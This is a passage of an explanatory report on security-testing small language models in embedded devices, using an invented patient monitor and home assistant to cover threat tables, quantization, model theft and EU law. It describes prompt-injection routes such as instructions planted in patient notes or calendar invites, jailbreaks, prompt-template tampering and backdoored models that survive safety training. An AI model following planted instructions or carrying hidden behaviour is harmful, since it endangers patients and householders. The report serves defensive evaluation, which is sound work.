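# Security evaluation of on-device language models in embedded and regulated devices

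## Language models on embedded devices and what a security evaluation is

A small language model has roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, or weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. It is small enough to run on a phone or an embedded board. An embedded device is a product with a built-in computer that serves a fixed purpose, such as a patient monitor or a home assistant. A security evaluation of a small language model in such a device is the planned work of finding out what an attacker could do to the model, or through it, and how much effort that would take. The evaluation has to cover the device as well as the model, because an attacker who fails to trick the model may still be able to copy, alter or crash it.

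Most of the familiar examples of on-device language models are in phones, browsers and cars. Apple (2025) described a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on its devices, and in 2026 it announced a successor of the same size and a larger model for its most capable chips. Google's Chrome browser includes a small model, Gemini Nano, that summarises text locally, according to *As We May Search* (2026). TechNews' *FEV 與微軟部署車端小語言模型，確保離線語音服務與高效運用記憶體* (2026) reported that the European engineering company FEV worked with Microsoft to run the Phi-4-mini model on an NVIDIA in-car computer, so that drivers can set up the dashboard by voice without a connection. Mercedes has begun to roll out a voice assistant, developed with the start-up Liquid AI, that can run entirely on board. The car uses cloud models when a question is too hard for the local one, according to Le Fil IA's *Mercedes lance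 une IA embarquée qui fonctionne même sans réseau* (2026).

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The software on the device splits the input into tokens, and the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

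Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito (2025) describe two phases of this work in *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising*, which measures small models on cheap hardware. In the prefill phase, the device processes the whole input and stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache. In the generation phase, it reuses those results to produce the answer one token at a time. A long input therefore takes more computing time at the start and more memory for as long as the conversation lasts.

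The maker's instructions, the user's question and any document the device fetches all go into one sequence of tokens. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* shows the layout for Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download. The maker's instructions come first, together with descriptions of the tools the model may use. The user's text follows, and the software appends any tool results. Special marker tokens show where each part begins and ends, but they are tokens too, and the model has learned how to respond to them only through training.

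A database, by contrast, can keep a command separate from the value that a user types into a form, so that the value never runs as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such barrier and only predicts the next token. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in text that the model will process. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that tells the screening software to approve the candidate.

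*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a passage's style can outweigh its markers in how a model internally represents the passage. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which kind of marker enclosed a passage. They used the same training text inside every kind of marker, so the classifier could not learn from differences in the text. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text. That case study used a model of about 20 billion parameters, larger than most on-device models, so a small model needs its own test.

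Better training will not eliminate prompt injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. An evaluator can still measure how often attacks succeed against a given product and how much harm they do, which the proof does not establish. These measurements are more useful to a maker than a search for a model that can never be injected.

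### Fitting the model onto the device

A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 1.5 GB at 4 bits, not counting overheads. Abstreiter and colleagues tested two boards with 8 GB of memory each, a Raspberry Pi 5 and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano. On the NVIDIA board, the operating system and background programs took up more than 1 GB before any model loaded.

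Storing weights in fewer bits is known as quantization. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, give the usual formula, which in simplified notation is:

q = clip(round(x / S) + Z, lowest, highest)

Here x is the original weight, S is a scale, Z is an offset and q is the whole number the device stores. Four bits can hold 16 values, say 0 to 15. With S = 0.1 and Z = 8, a weight of 0.34 is divided by 0.1 to give 3.4, which rounds to 3, and adding 8 gives 11. The software later turns 11 back into (11 − 8) × 0.1 = 0.3, an error of 0.04. A weight of 2.0 would become 28, which is out of range, so the formula clips it to 15 and the software recovers only 0.7. In practice, each group of weights gets its own scale to keep such errors small.

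Going from 16 bits to 4 should cut memory use to a quarter, but the real saving is usually smaller. Abstreiter and colleagues measured reductions by a factor of 1.7 to 3. One of the two 4-bit formats they tried apparently needed extra memory because the software rearranged the weights to suit the processor. The key-value cache also takes up more memory as the text gets longer. When the researchers roughly doubled the text limit from 512 tokens, their largest model slowed sharply on the processor, and on the graphics chip it made the device crash and restart.

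Google estimates that the smallest version of Gemma 4 needs 11.4 GB of memory at 16 bits, 2.9 GB at 4 bits and about 1.1 GB in a special build for phones, not counting the key-value cache. Part of this reduction comes from quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate for it. Apple's 2025 on-device model used the same approach at 2 bits.

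Compression also changes how the model behaves. Abstreiter and colleagues found that quantized models predicted text less well than the 16-bit originals, with the largest losses in the smallest models, although accuracy on common-sense questions did not drop significantly. These tests don't measure whether a model still refuses the requests it should, so an evaluator has to test refusals on the compressed build that ships.

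The range of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters is a convention, and other papers use different limits. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) covers models from 0.5 to 9 billion, on the grounds that smaller ones often reason too poorly to be much help and larger ones typically don't fit in a phone's memory. Speed also affects which sizes are practical. On the Raspberry Pi 5, models of up to 3 or 4 billion parameters, depending on the 4-bit format, produced text faster than people read it.

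Recent products have extended the range in both directions. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that the company shrank from about 54 GB to 3.9 GB, small enough to fit on an iPhone. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters, but it stays in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. At the other end, TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* reports on a 28.9-million-parameter model that writes simple stories on a $10 microcontroller. An evaluator should therefore record the memory a model occupies and its exact build, since the parameter count alone is a poor guide to either.

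### The parts of an on-device system

The model is one component among several, and each of the others gives an attacker a different way in.

| Part | What it does | Why it matters for security |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Holds the weights, usually in quantized form | Whoever copies the file has the model, and whoever changes it can change the answers |
| Inference software | Loads the model file and computes the answers; llama.cpp is a common example | An ordinary software flaw here can expose the rest of the device |
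| System prompt | Gives the model the maker's standing instructions | It shares one token sequence with untrusted text |
| Tools | Carry out actions such as setting an alarm or looking up a record | They determine how much harm a successful injection can do |
| Accelerator chip | Speeds up the model's arithmetic | It often works outside the device's protected area |
| Trusted execution environment | Isolates code and data from the main operating system | It protects only what the maker places inside it |

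To use a tool, a model produces text in an agreed format that names a function and its inputs. The application around the model picks out that text, runs the function and adds the result to the token sequence, and the model continues from there. Ordinary code in the application can therefore refuse a request, whatever the model has produced. David C recommends relying more on fixed safeguards of this kind than on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

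Language models fit badly into the trusted execution environment, which would be the natural place to keep their weights secret. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why for TrustZone, the version on Arm processors. Existing TrustZone software is designed for small programs, but an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs about 8 GB of memory. Phones also normally leave the accelerator chip outside the protected area because other apps need it. Without the accelerator, the team's test board took 164 seconds to process a 512-token input.

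Their prototype loads the weights piece by piece and lets the protected area use the accelerator temporarily. Compared with a similar unprotected setup, it took on average 5% to 28% longer to produce the first token, depending on the model and task, and generated text up to 5% more slowly. This kind of protection is evidently feasible, but an evaluator cannot assume a product has it just because the chip supports TrustZone.

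### How a device differs from a cloud service

A cloud provider keeps its model on its own servers. Customers can send it text but don't have the weights, and the provider can slow down or block suspicious accounts. An on-device model's weights are stored on the device itself, so an attacker who buys the device can open the case, read the storage and try as many inputs as they like, with no connection to the maker. After copying the model file, the attacker can continue testing on a faster computer. According to an earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues, most mobile apps leave their models unprotected, and the rest encrypt the file but leave readable weights in memory while the model runs. An attack that works on one unit will probably work on every other unit with the same software.

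The maker is also less likely to notice an attack. David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones can serve as a warning. On a device, an attacker can make those attempts without the maker seeing them. The maker could have its devices send logs back, but that would undercut one of the main reasons for running the model locally.

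Flaws in a model also take longer to fix on a device. A cloud provider can replace a model for all its customers at once, whereas a device may be offline, or its owner may ignore the update. Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks* notes that some devices will stay in the field for a decade or more. In the same article, Dana Neustadter of the chip-design company Synopsys points out that models on people's own devices are mostly not protected by professional IT staff, as those in a data centre are. The maker of a regulated product may also need new tests before it can release a new model.

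Devices also have little room for extra defences. Cloud services can run a second model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. On a device, even a 1-billion-parameter filter at 4 bits would take another 0.5 GB of memory and delay every answer. Ram Natarajan of the chipmaker SiMa told Semiconductor Engineering that encrypting the weights in memory adds to cost and power use and reduces performance.

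Running the model locally has security benefits. User data can stay on the device, which matters most in fields such as healthcare, where rules often restrict sending it elsewhere. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) adds that local processing reduces exposure to attacks over the network. There is also no shared server whose breach would expose every user's conversations at once. These benefits apply only to requests that stay local. The Mercedes assistant and Apple's system both send some requests to servers, so an evaluator needs to find out which ones and what data goes with them.

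Research on defences has not kept pace with research on attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works on on-device AI from 2019 to 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, such as the model itself, and half of the defence papers addressed that problem. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make a model fail, but none of the defence papers addressed these. The figures cover many kinds of AI model and reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often attacks happen. But they suggest that a maker will not find a ready-made, well-studied defence for every weakness that an evaluation reveals.

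### Evaluation, conformity assessment and certification

A security evaluation produces evidence of what particular attacks achieved against a particular version of a product. Conformity assessment is a legal procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements for sale. Depending on the law and the type of product, the maker may carry it out alone or need a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product meets the requirements of a named scheme. The same test results can be used in all three, but one cannot replace another. For instance, a certificate for the processor does not show how the model responds to an instruction hidden in a document.

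The evaluator first defines which device and version to test, what needs protecting and from whom. This report uses two invented products as examples throughout, a bedside patient monitor and a home voice assistant that share one model. The evaluator then establishes which laws apply and who will judge the evidence, since both affect what to test and how to record it. Testing begins with prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give output it was trained to refuse. It then covers the effects of compression, theft of the model or its secrets, and finally tampering, software flaws and overload. The evaluator should settle sample sizes and pass marks before testing begins, although the reasoning behind them is easier to follow once the tests are familiar. After testing, the evaluator writes up the results against published standards and uses existing certificates for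 parts of the product. Later updates and newly reported vulnerabilities determine which tests the evaluator has to repeat.

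## Setting the scope: the device, its assets and its attackers

The target of evaluation is the exact product, version and configuration that the evaluator tests and the report covers. A device with a language model needs a more detailed description than most electronics, because its maker can rewrite the model's instructions or compress the model further and still sell the device under the same name.

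The patient monitor and the home assistant run the same 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes up 1.5 GB. Each generates 10 tokens per second, uses 0.5 joules per token and has a 15 watt-hour battery. A 200-token answer therefore takes 20 seconds and 100 joules, not counting input processing. The battery holds 54,000 joules, enough for 108,000 tokens, or three hours of continuous output if nothing else on the device used power.

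The monitor summarises a patient's readings and the notes in the patient's record, and nurses can type questions on its touchscreen. It can also propose new alarm limits, which take effect only when a nurse confirms them. The underlying model is public, but the monitor's maker has tuned it on notes from partner hospitals. The tuning produced an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. The home assistant uses the public model unchanged. It answers spoken requests, reads out calendar entries, locks and unlocks the doors and sets the heating. An evaluator scopes the two products the same way, although the law treats them differently.

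### Recording the target of evaluation

The record for the monitor might look like this. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and runs the device.

| Item | Entry for the monitor | What may change if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware revision | Board revision and memory chips | Resistance to physical attacks |
| Firmware and inference software | Version and hash of each | Software flaws, and how the device assembles the model's input |
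| Model file and adapter | Name, size and hash of each | Everything the model produces |
| Quantization format | Exact name of the 4-bit format | Refusals and resistance to prompt injection |
| System prompt | Full text | The instructions an attacker has to overcome |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, at most 200 tokens per answer | How much answers vary and how long they get |
| Tools and permissions | Read measurements, read notes, propose alarm limits | The harm a successful attack can do |

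Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero it always picks the most likely token, so repeating an attack usually gives the same result. At a higher temperature, an attack that fails in the first trial may succeed in the fifth, so a tester who tried it only once would miss it.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the hash. The evaluator should compute it from the files on a unit like those on sale, because the files on the maker's build server may not be the ones that shipped. The hash also has to cover the whole model file. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how formats such as GGUF can package the weights with the template that arranges instructions and user text into one sequence. An attacker who edits the template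 can add hidden instructions or redirect tool calls without changing the weights, so a hash of the weights alone would stay the same.

Test results for one build of a model can be badly wrong for another. In *AQUA-LLM*, Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025) sent six small open models prompt injections asking for help with cybercrime. On average, 52.25% succeeded against the original models and 77.92% against their 4-bit versions. On these averages, a maker who tested the original but shipped the 4-bit version would report that about half of such attacks succeed, when more than three quarters do.

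The maker could not fix such a report by adding a safety margin, because compressed models can also do better than the originals. After the team tuned the models to answer security questions, attacks succeeded less often against the 4-bit versions than against the tuned originals, at 64.58% against 84.08% on one of two question sets. Each result rests on only 50 or 100 prompts, another language model judged the answers, and the tests ran on a server. The exact percentages won't apply to other products, but the finding that compression and tuning interact is another reason to test the build that ships.

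Changing what a model is permitted to do can make a report misleading even when its measurements are still correct. Suppose an evaluator finds that 5% of planted instructions lead the monitor to propose a dangerous alarm limit, and that a nurse has to confirm each proposal. The maker then releases firmware that applies proposals automatically. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, may still be 5%, but each success now changes a patient's alarm limit.

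Some results remain valid after a change. For example, changing the decoding settings doesn't affect how hard it is to read the storage chip. If the evaluator notes which items in the record each test depended on, the maker can later see which results still hold.

The evaluator should also record where the target ends. The hospital's record server is outside the monitor's target, so the evaluator has to write down any assumption about it, such as that only staff can edit notes. If patients can add text through an online admission form, that assumption is false and the evaluator has to redo the tests that relied on it.

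### The assets and the harm if they are lost

An asset is anything on the device that an attacker might want to copy, change or block.

| Asset | Harm on the monitor | Harm on the home assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Altered weights could distort every summary; copying the public base model costs the maker little | Altered weights could make the assistant misuse its tools; copying costs the maker little |
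| Adapter file | A competitor gets the private tuning, and patients whose notes went into it may lose privacy | None, as there is no adapter |
| System prompt | An attacker learns the maker's clinical rules and can plan around them | An attacker learns which tools exist and how the assistant calls them |
| User data | Readings, notes and the patient's identity leak | Recordings and calendar entries leak, including when the house is empty |
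| Actions the model can trigger | A misleading summary or alarm limit hides a patient's deterioration | A door unlocks for a burglar, or the heating goes off in freezing weather |

Summaries belong with the actions because nurses may act on them. A model with no tools can still do harm if people rely on what it writes.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides attackers' goals for generative AI into four groups: disrupting a system's availability, corrupting its output, obtaining private information and getting around the limits on its use. Checking each asset against all four helps find harms that are easy to overlook. For example, the public weights don't need to be kept secret, but their integrity matters a great deal. Availability matters more on the monitor than on the assistant, and the evaluator should confirm that the ordinary alarms still sound when the model hangs.

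The adapter carries a privacy risk that is separate from its commercial value. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. NIST points out that membership alone can reveal private information, as in a medical study of patients with a rare disease. The monitor's maker therefore needs to know whose notes were used to train the adapter and whether anyone removed the identifying details.

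Parts of the input that users never see can also contain secrets. In 2026 the software security foundation OWASP renamed one of its risks for language model applications from system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new name covers any text not meant for users that an attacker can get the model to repeat. On the monitor, that includes notes the software has fetched as well as the maker's instructions.

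### Four attackers, defined by their access

Testing what an attacker can reach is easier than guessing who the attacker is or why they are attacking. Four kinds of access cover most attacks on either device.

An outside writer can only place data where the model will later read it. On the monitor, the writer could be a patient who types into an admission form that feeds the record. On the home assistant, it could be a stranger who sends a calendar invitation. The outside writer never touches the device and may not see the result.

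A user speaks or types to the model directly. Users include people the maker did not plan for, such as a visitor at a patient's bedside or someone shouting to a home assistant through an open window. A user also sees or hears the model's answers and can adjust the next attempt.

A local program is other software on the same device, such as a third-party app or a component an attacker has already taken over. It doesn't control the operating system, but it shares the processor and perhaps some files with the model.

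A workbench attacker has bought, borrowed or stolen a unit and can open it, connect equipment to the circuit board and take as long as they like. Some certification schemes score how much time, skill and equipment such an attack needs, so the evaluator should record these from the start.

These classes overlap only partly with the capabilities in NIST's taxonomy. The outside writer, who can modify documents the model will read, has what NIST calls "resource control". The user has "query access", and a workbench attacker who can rewrite the storage has "model control". The fourth capability is control of training data. The taxonomy has no separate capability for a program that runs beside the model on the same processor.

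An evaluation should state the attacker's access precisely, because the names of attacks can obscure it. Gungor and colleagues describe an adversary who can write to system logs, alerts or user queries, and call all of this direct prompt injection. In their tests, however, they prompted the models as a user would, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who can only write to a log.

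Attackers can also work together. An attack will probably work on other units with the same software, so a workbench attacker could refine an instruction on one monitor and give it to an outside writer, who would need no technical skill to use it. If a copy of the model is obtainable, the evaluator should let the people who test for planted instructions practise on one too.

Severity scores for single devices can hide this. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rated eleven attacks on machine learning in microcontrollers on a common severity scale that runs up to 10. Attacks that need physical access scored between 4.2 and 6.1, and attacks from a nearby network scored between 6.5 and 7.5. These scores all assume that the damage stays within the component under attack. An evaluator who tested threats strictly in order of score might leave physical attacks until last,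 although what an attacker learns from physical access to one device could work on every unit sold.

None of the four classes covers someone who tampers with the model before it reaches the factory. NIST cites research in which hidden malicious behaviour in a pre-trained model survived later tuning and additional safety training. Tests on the finished device will probably miss such behaviour unless they happen to trigger it. The evaluator can at least check where the model came from and compare its hash with the publisher's. NIST also suggests designing the application as if the model were untrusted, which limits the damage if these checks miss something.

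### The threat table for the monitor

Each row of the table is a threat that the evaluator either tests or gives a reason for leaving out. In these tests, a side channel is a leak of information through timing, power use, electromagnetic emission or memory access, and fault injection means disturbing the hardware so that it computes or stores a wrong value.

| Attacker | Entry point | Asset | Harm | Test |
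|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside writer | Notes in the record | Alarm-limit proposals | A nurse confirms a limit that hides a deterioration | Plant test instructions in notes and count the proposals that follow them |
| Outside writer | Notes in the record | Summaries | A summary leaves out a dangerous reading | Plant test instructions and compare the summaries with the readings |
| Outside writer | Very long notes | Summaries | Summaries arrive late and the battery runs down | Measure time, energy and memory use as notes get longer |
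| User | Touchscreen | User data | A visitor sees the previous patient's details | Enter marked test data, switch patients and try to recover it |
| User | Touchscreen | System prompt | An attacker learns the maker's clinical rules | Measure how much of the prompt the model reveals |
| User | Touchscreen | Answers | The model gives treatment advice that its training should prevent | Run jailbreak tests on the 4-bit build |
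| Local program | Shared memory and processor | User data | Another program learns what the model is reading | Test memory access and side channels |
| Local program | Files and settings | Model file and system prompt | Every later summary changes | Alter each file and check whether the monitor refuses to load it |
| Workbench attacker | Storage and debug port | Adapter | A competitor copies the private tuning | Try to copy the adapter from storage and memory |
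| Workbench attacker | Memory and power supply | Weights | Wrong values distort the summaries | Test fault injection |

The device's speed limits how much of this an evaluator can do on one unit. Generating 200-token answers to a thousand attempts takes more than five and a half hours and would use almost two full batteries. An evaluator may therefore want to run most of the text-based tests on several units at once, or on a faster computer with an identical build, and repeat a sample on the monitor itself.

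### Removing a permission

If the maker removes the alarm-limit tool, the first threat in the table no longer applies, because the application has no function that would accept a proposal produced by planted instructions. Those instructions can still distort a summary, so the evaluator keeps the summary threat and its test.

The removal has to happen in the application's code, because an injected instruction may override a line in the system prompt. The evaluator should call the function directly and confirm that the device rejects the call.

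Restricting what the model reads can remove more threats at once. If the monitor summarised only numerical readings, the outside writer would lose all three routes in the table, but nurses would no longer get a summary of the notes, which may be the main reason the monitor has a language model. Replacing free typing on the touchscreen with a few fixed buttons would remove most of the user's opportunities to attack, but it would do nothing against a local program or a workbench attacker.

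A confirmation step reduces a threat but does not remove it, because nurses who have accepted a hundred sensible proposals may accept the next one without reading it closely. A fixed range in the code is more dependable because it limits the harm even when both the model and the nurse make a mistake. The maker of the home assistant could let the model lock doors but require a PIN, checked by ordinary code, to unlock them. An attacker could then no longer use a calendar invitation to unlock the door, but might still use one to turn the heating off.

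### Public and private weights

An attacker gains very little by copying the home assistant's weights, since anyone can download the same model. The evaluator can drop that threat from the assistant's table if the file's hash matches that of the public model. Threats that involve changing the file stay in the table, because public weights are as easy to tamper with as private ones.

Public weights make other attacks easier to prepare. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends guarding against model theft because many input attacks become "dramatically easier" with access to the model, but it makes an exception for models that are already public, which every attacker can access from the start. The evaluator should therefore assume that even an outside writer has a full copy of the assistant's model to practise on.

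Copying matters more on the monitor, because whoever copies the adapter gets the maker's private work, a possible source of patient information and a complete model on which to prepare attacks. Some makers merge the adapter into the main model, as Gungor and colleagues did in their experiments, so a single stolen file contains both.

Attackers can practise on the public base model even if the adapter is kept secret. MITRE describes this approach for predictive models such as image classifiers, where an attack developed on a sufficiently similar model will probably work on the target. How well such an attack works on a tuned language model depends on how much the tuning changed, so the evaluator should try attacks developed on the base model against the finished monitor.

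### Using the general threat catalogues

Three public catalogues can reveal threats missing from the table. It is best to draft the table first and then go through each catalogue, adding a row for each missing threat or noting why it does not apply.

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is useful for naming attacks and for thinking about attackers' goals and access. Its account of model extraction mentions side channels but assumes a cloud provider that wants to keep a model confidential while customers send it queries. The defences it lists include limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones, though it says determined attackers can get around them. Neither defence helps against an attacker who owns the device and can read the model file from storage.

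MITRE's catalogue is more detailed. Release 2026.07 lists specific techniques under 16 tactics, which are the stages and aims of an attack. It also rates techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. A technique with real-world use belongs near the top of an evaluator's list, but a lower rating is weak grounds for skipping one on a new kind of device. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue is now released monthly, so the evaluator should record which release they used.

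Some entries in the catalogue suit embedded devices well, such as those on altered prompt templates and on reusing one attack against many units. Others need adapting. MITRE describes cost harvesting, in which an attacker runs up a victim's computing costs, as especially relevant to pay-per-use cloud services. The long inputs used in such an attack would also drain the monitor's battery and delay its next summary, which an evaluator might overlook because nobody pays per query.

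OWASP (2026) publishes the shortest of the three, a list of ten risks for applications that use language models, with references to the NIST and MITRE catalogues. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the first three as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it should have). All three apply to both example devices. The entry on weaknesses in vector databases, which find documents by similarity of meaning, does not apply to the monitor if its software fetches notes by patient number.

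The order of the list is a poor guide to priorities on a particular device. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP analysed 7,714 incidents for the new edition but still based the ranking mainly on a community vote, which did not always match the incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place despite a limited number of recorded incidents. Attacks on devices that send no logs to their makers are also less likely to appear in incident data.

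A more serious gap for on-device models is that the list has no separate entry for model theft. Real Python notes that OWASP dropped that entry in 2025, and the 2026 edition kept the same ten categories. An evaluator who used only this list could easily miss the theft of the monitor's adapter.

All three catalogues concentrate on the AI system, so the evaluator needs another source for the rest of the device. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers conventional attacks on computers and networks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists version 20, from October 2026, as current, with separate sections for mobile devices and industrial control systems. The mobile section is a reasonable starting point for threats from other programs on the device, although neither section was written for a patient monitor.

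## Finding which laws apply and who judges the evidence

The monitor and the home assistant run the same model and could share most of a test plan, but different laws apply to them and different people will judge the results. The evaluator needs to identify those laws and assessors before testing, because assessors want different things documented. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, asks how independent the penetration testers were, and a maker can't change that after its own developers have run all the tests.

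### A decision procedure

Answering six questions is enough to identify the laws and the assessor for most devices. The order of the questions matters because a law for one kind of product often applies instead of a general one.

1. Where will the maker sell the device? Each market has its own laws and assessors.
2. What is the device for? The maker answers this through its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A device for monitoring patients falls under medical device law, and vehicles, aircraft and machinery have laws of their own.
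3. If the device is for sale in the EU, does the Cyber Resilience Act apply? It covers most products that can connect to another device or a network, but excludes several kinds that have their own cybersecurity rules.
4. Which class does the device belong to under each law? The class usually decides whether the maker can assess the product alone.
5. Does the model, or the system built around it, belong to the high-risk class of the EU AI Act?
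6. When will the first unit go on sale? Several of these laws take effect in stages between now and August 2028.

For each law that applies, the evaluator notes who judges the evidence, what that assessor expects and from what date. Giving the model a new permission can change these answers, so the evaluator should repeat the procedure whenever the target of evaluation changes.

### The two routes into the AI Act's high-risk class

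The AI Act reserves most of its technical requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 6(2) covers systems for the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and emotion recognition as examples. Neither example device does any of these things.

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment. Annex I lists those laws. A system is high-risk by this route only if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

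*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026 (European Parliament and Council, 2026). A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only helps users, saves time or adds convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use home heating to illustrate what counts as a safety component. An AI system that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently may be one, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules heating around a household's habits is not a safety component if the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill. The guidelines date from May 2026, before the final amendments, but the amended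 definition keeps the same two tests.

The home assistant is harder to classify than a thermostat. It can unlock doors, and it could harm a frail resident by turning off the heating in freezing weather. The draft guidelines mention smart door locks and thermostats as home products that might count as safety components, depending on their design, so the assistant could meet the first condition.

The assistant probably doesn't meet the second condition. As a radio product, it falls under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, which lets makers assess ordinary safety risks themselves. The directive can require a notified body to assess network security or privacy, but under the amended AI Act, a third-party assessment required only for risks other than health and safety doesn't count. On this reading, the assistant is not high-risk. That could change if the maker let the model control a gas burner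 directly, because the EU's gas appliance law requires third-party assessment for safety.

### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its main security requirement is in paragraph 5. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The protections must suit the circumstances and risks and, where appropriate, address five kinds of AI-specific problem, all of which could affect the monitor.

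| Problem named in Article 15(5) | How it could occur on the monitor | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone puts false notes into the hospital data used for tuning | Where the notes came from and who could edit them |
| Model poisoning | The public base model contains hidden behaviour | The publisher's identity and the file's hash |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Text in a patient's notes leads the model to leave out a dangerous reading | How often such text succeeds on the shipped build |
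| Confidentiality attacks | Someone copies the adapter or recovers a patient's details from it | Access to the file, and leaks in the model's answers |
| Model flaws | Compression weakens the model's refusals | Refusal tests on the 4-bit build |

The list does not name prompt injection, but the general requirement still covers it, since an outsider who plants an instruction is trying to alter the system's output. It is less clear whether the requirement covers jailbreaks. A visitor who types on the monitor's touchscreen is an unauthorised third party, but a nurse authorised to use it is not, even if the nurse gets the model to give treatment advice that it should refuse. It is safest to report results for each attacker separately, so that an assessor can apply either reading of the requirement.

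Article 15(5) also sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test method. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. compare the article with machine learning research and find shortcomings that they hope standards will address. A European standard on this requirement, prEN 18282, is still a draft. For now, the maker has to choose its own pass marks and explain why they suit the risk.

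### The new dates, and how machinery and medical devices fare

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also postponed the high-risk requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended text on EUR-Lex sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III use
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under an Annex I law.

Under a transitional rule, if the monitor's maker lawfully sells one unit before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The maker should keep proof of the first sale and of the exact design at that time. A hospital's purchasing department may still ask for Article 15(5) evidence.

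The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which still includes medical devices. Products in Section B get equivalent requirements through their own laws. The July regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B and requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of industrial robots will therefore look for their AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation.

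Medical devices stayed in Section A, so a high-risk monitor has to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act, though one assessment can cover both. Notified bodies for medical devices may also assess the AI requirements if their existing designation shows they have the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because a Section A law already gives equal protection.

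This arrangement may not last. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), it would also amend Annex I of the AI Act. The revision would move medical devices to Section B, as has now happened with machinery. Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that a further vote in Parliament was due in December. EU governments adopted their own position on 8 December 2026, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on one text, so the monitor's maker should plan for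 the present law and check again before August 2028.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software that can connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. It also covers the maker's own remote processing if the product needs it for one of its functions. If the home assistant sent difficult questions to the maker's server, that server software would be part of the product under the act.

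The act excludes medical devices, certified aviation products, marine equipment, and vehicles and their parts covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation. The monitor is therefore excluded, but the act could still cover a companion phone app with no medical purpose, or an assistant that a driver buys separately and plugs into the car.

The class of a product depends on its core function.

| Class | Examples | When the maker can assess the product alone |
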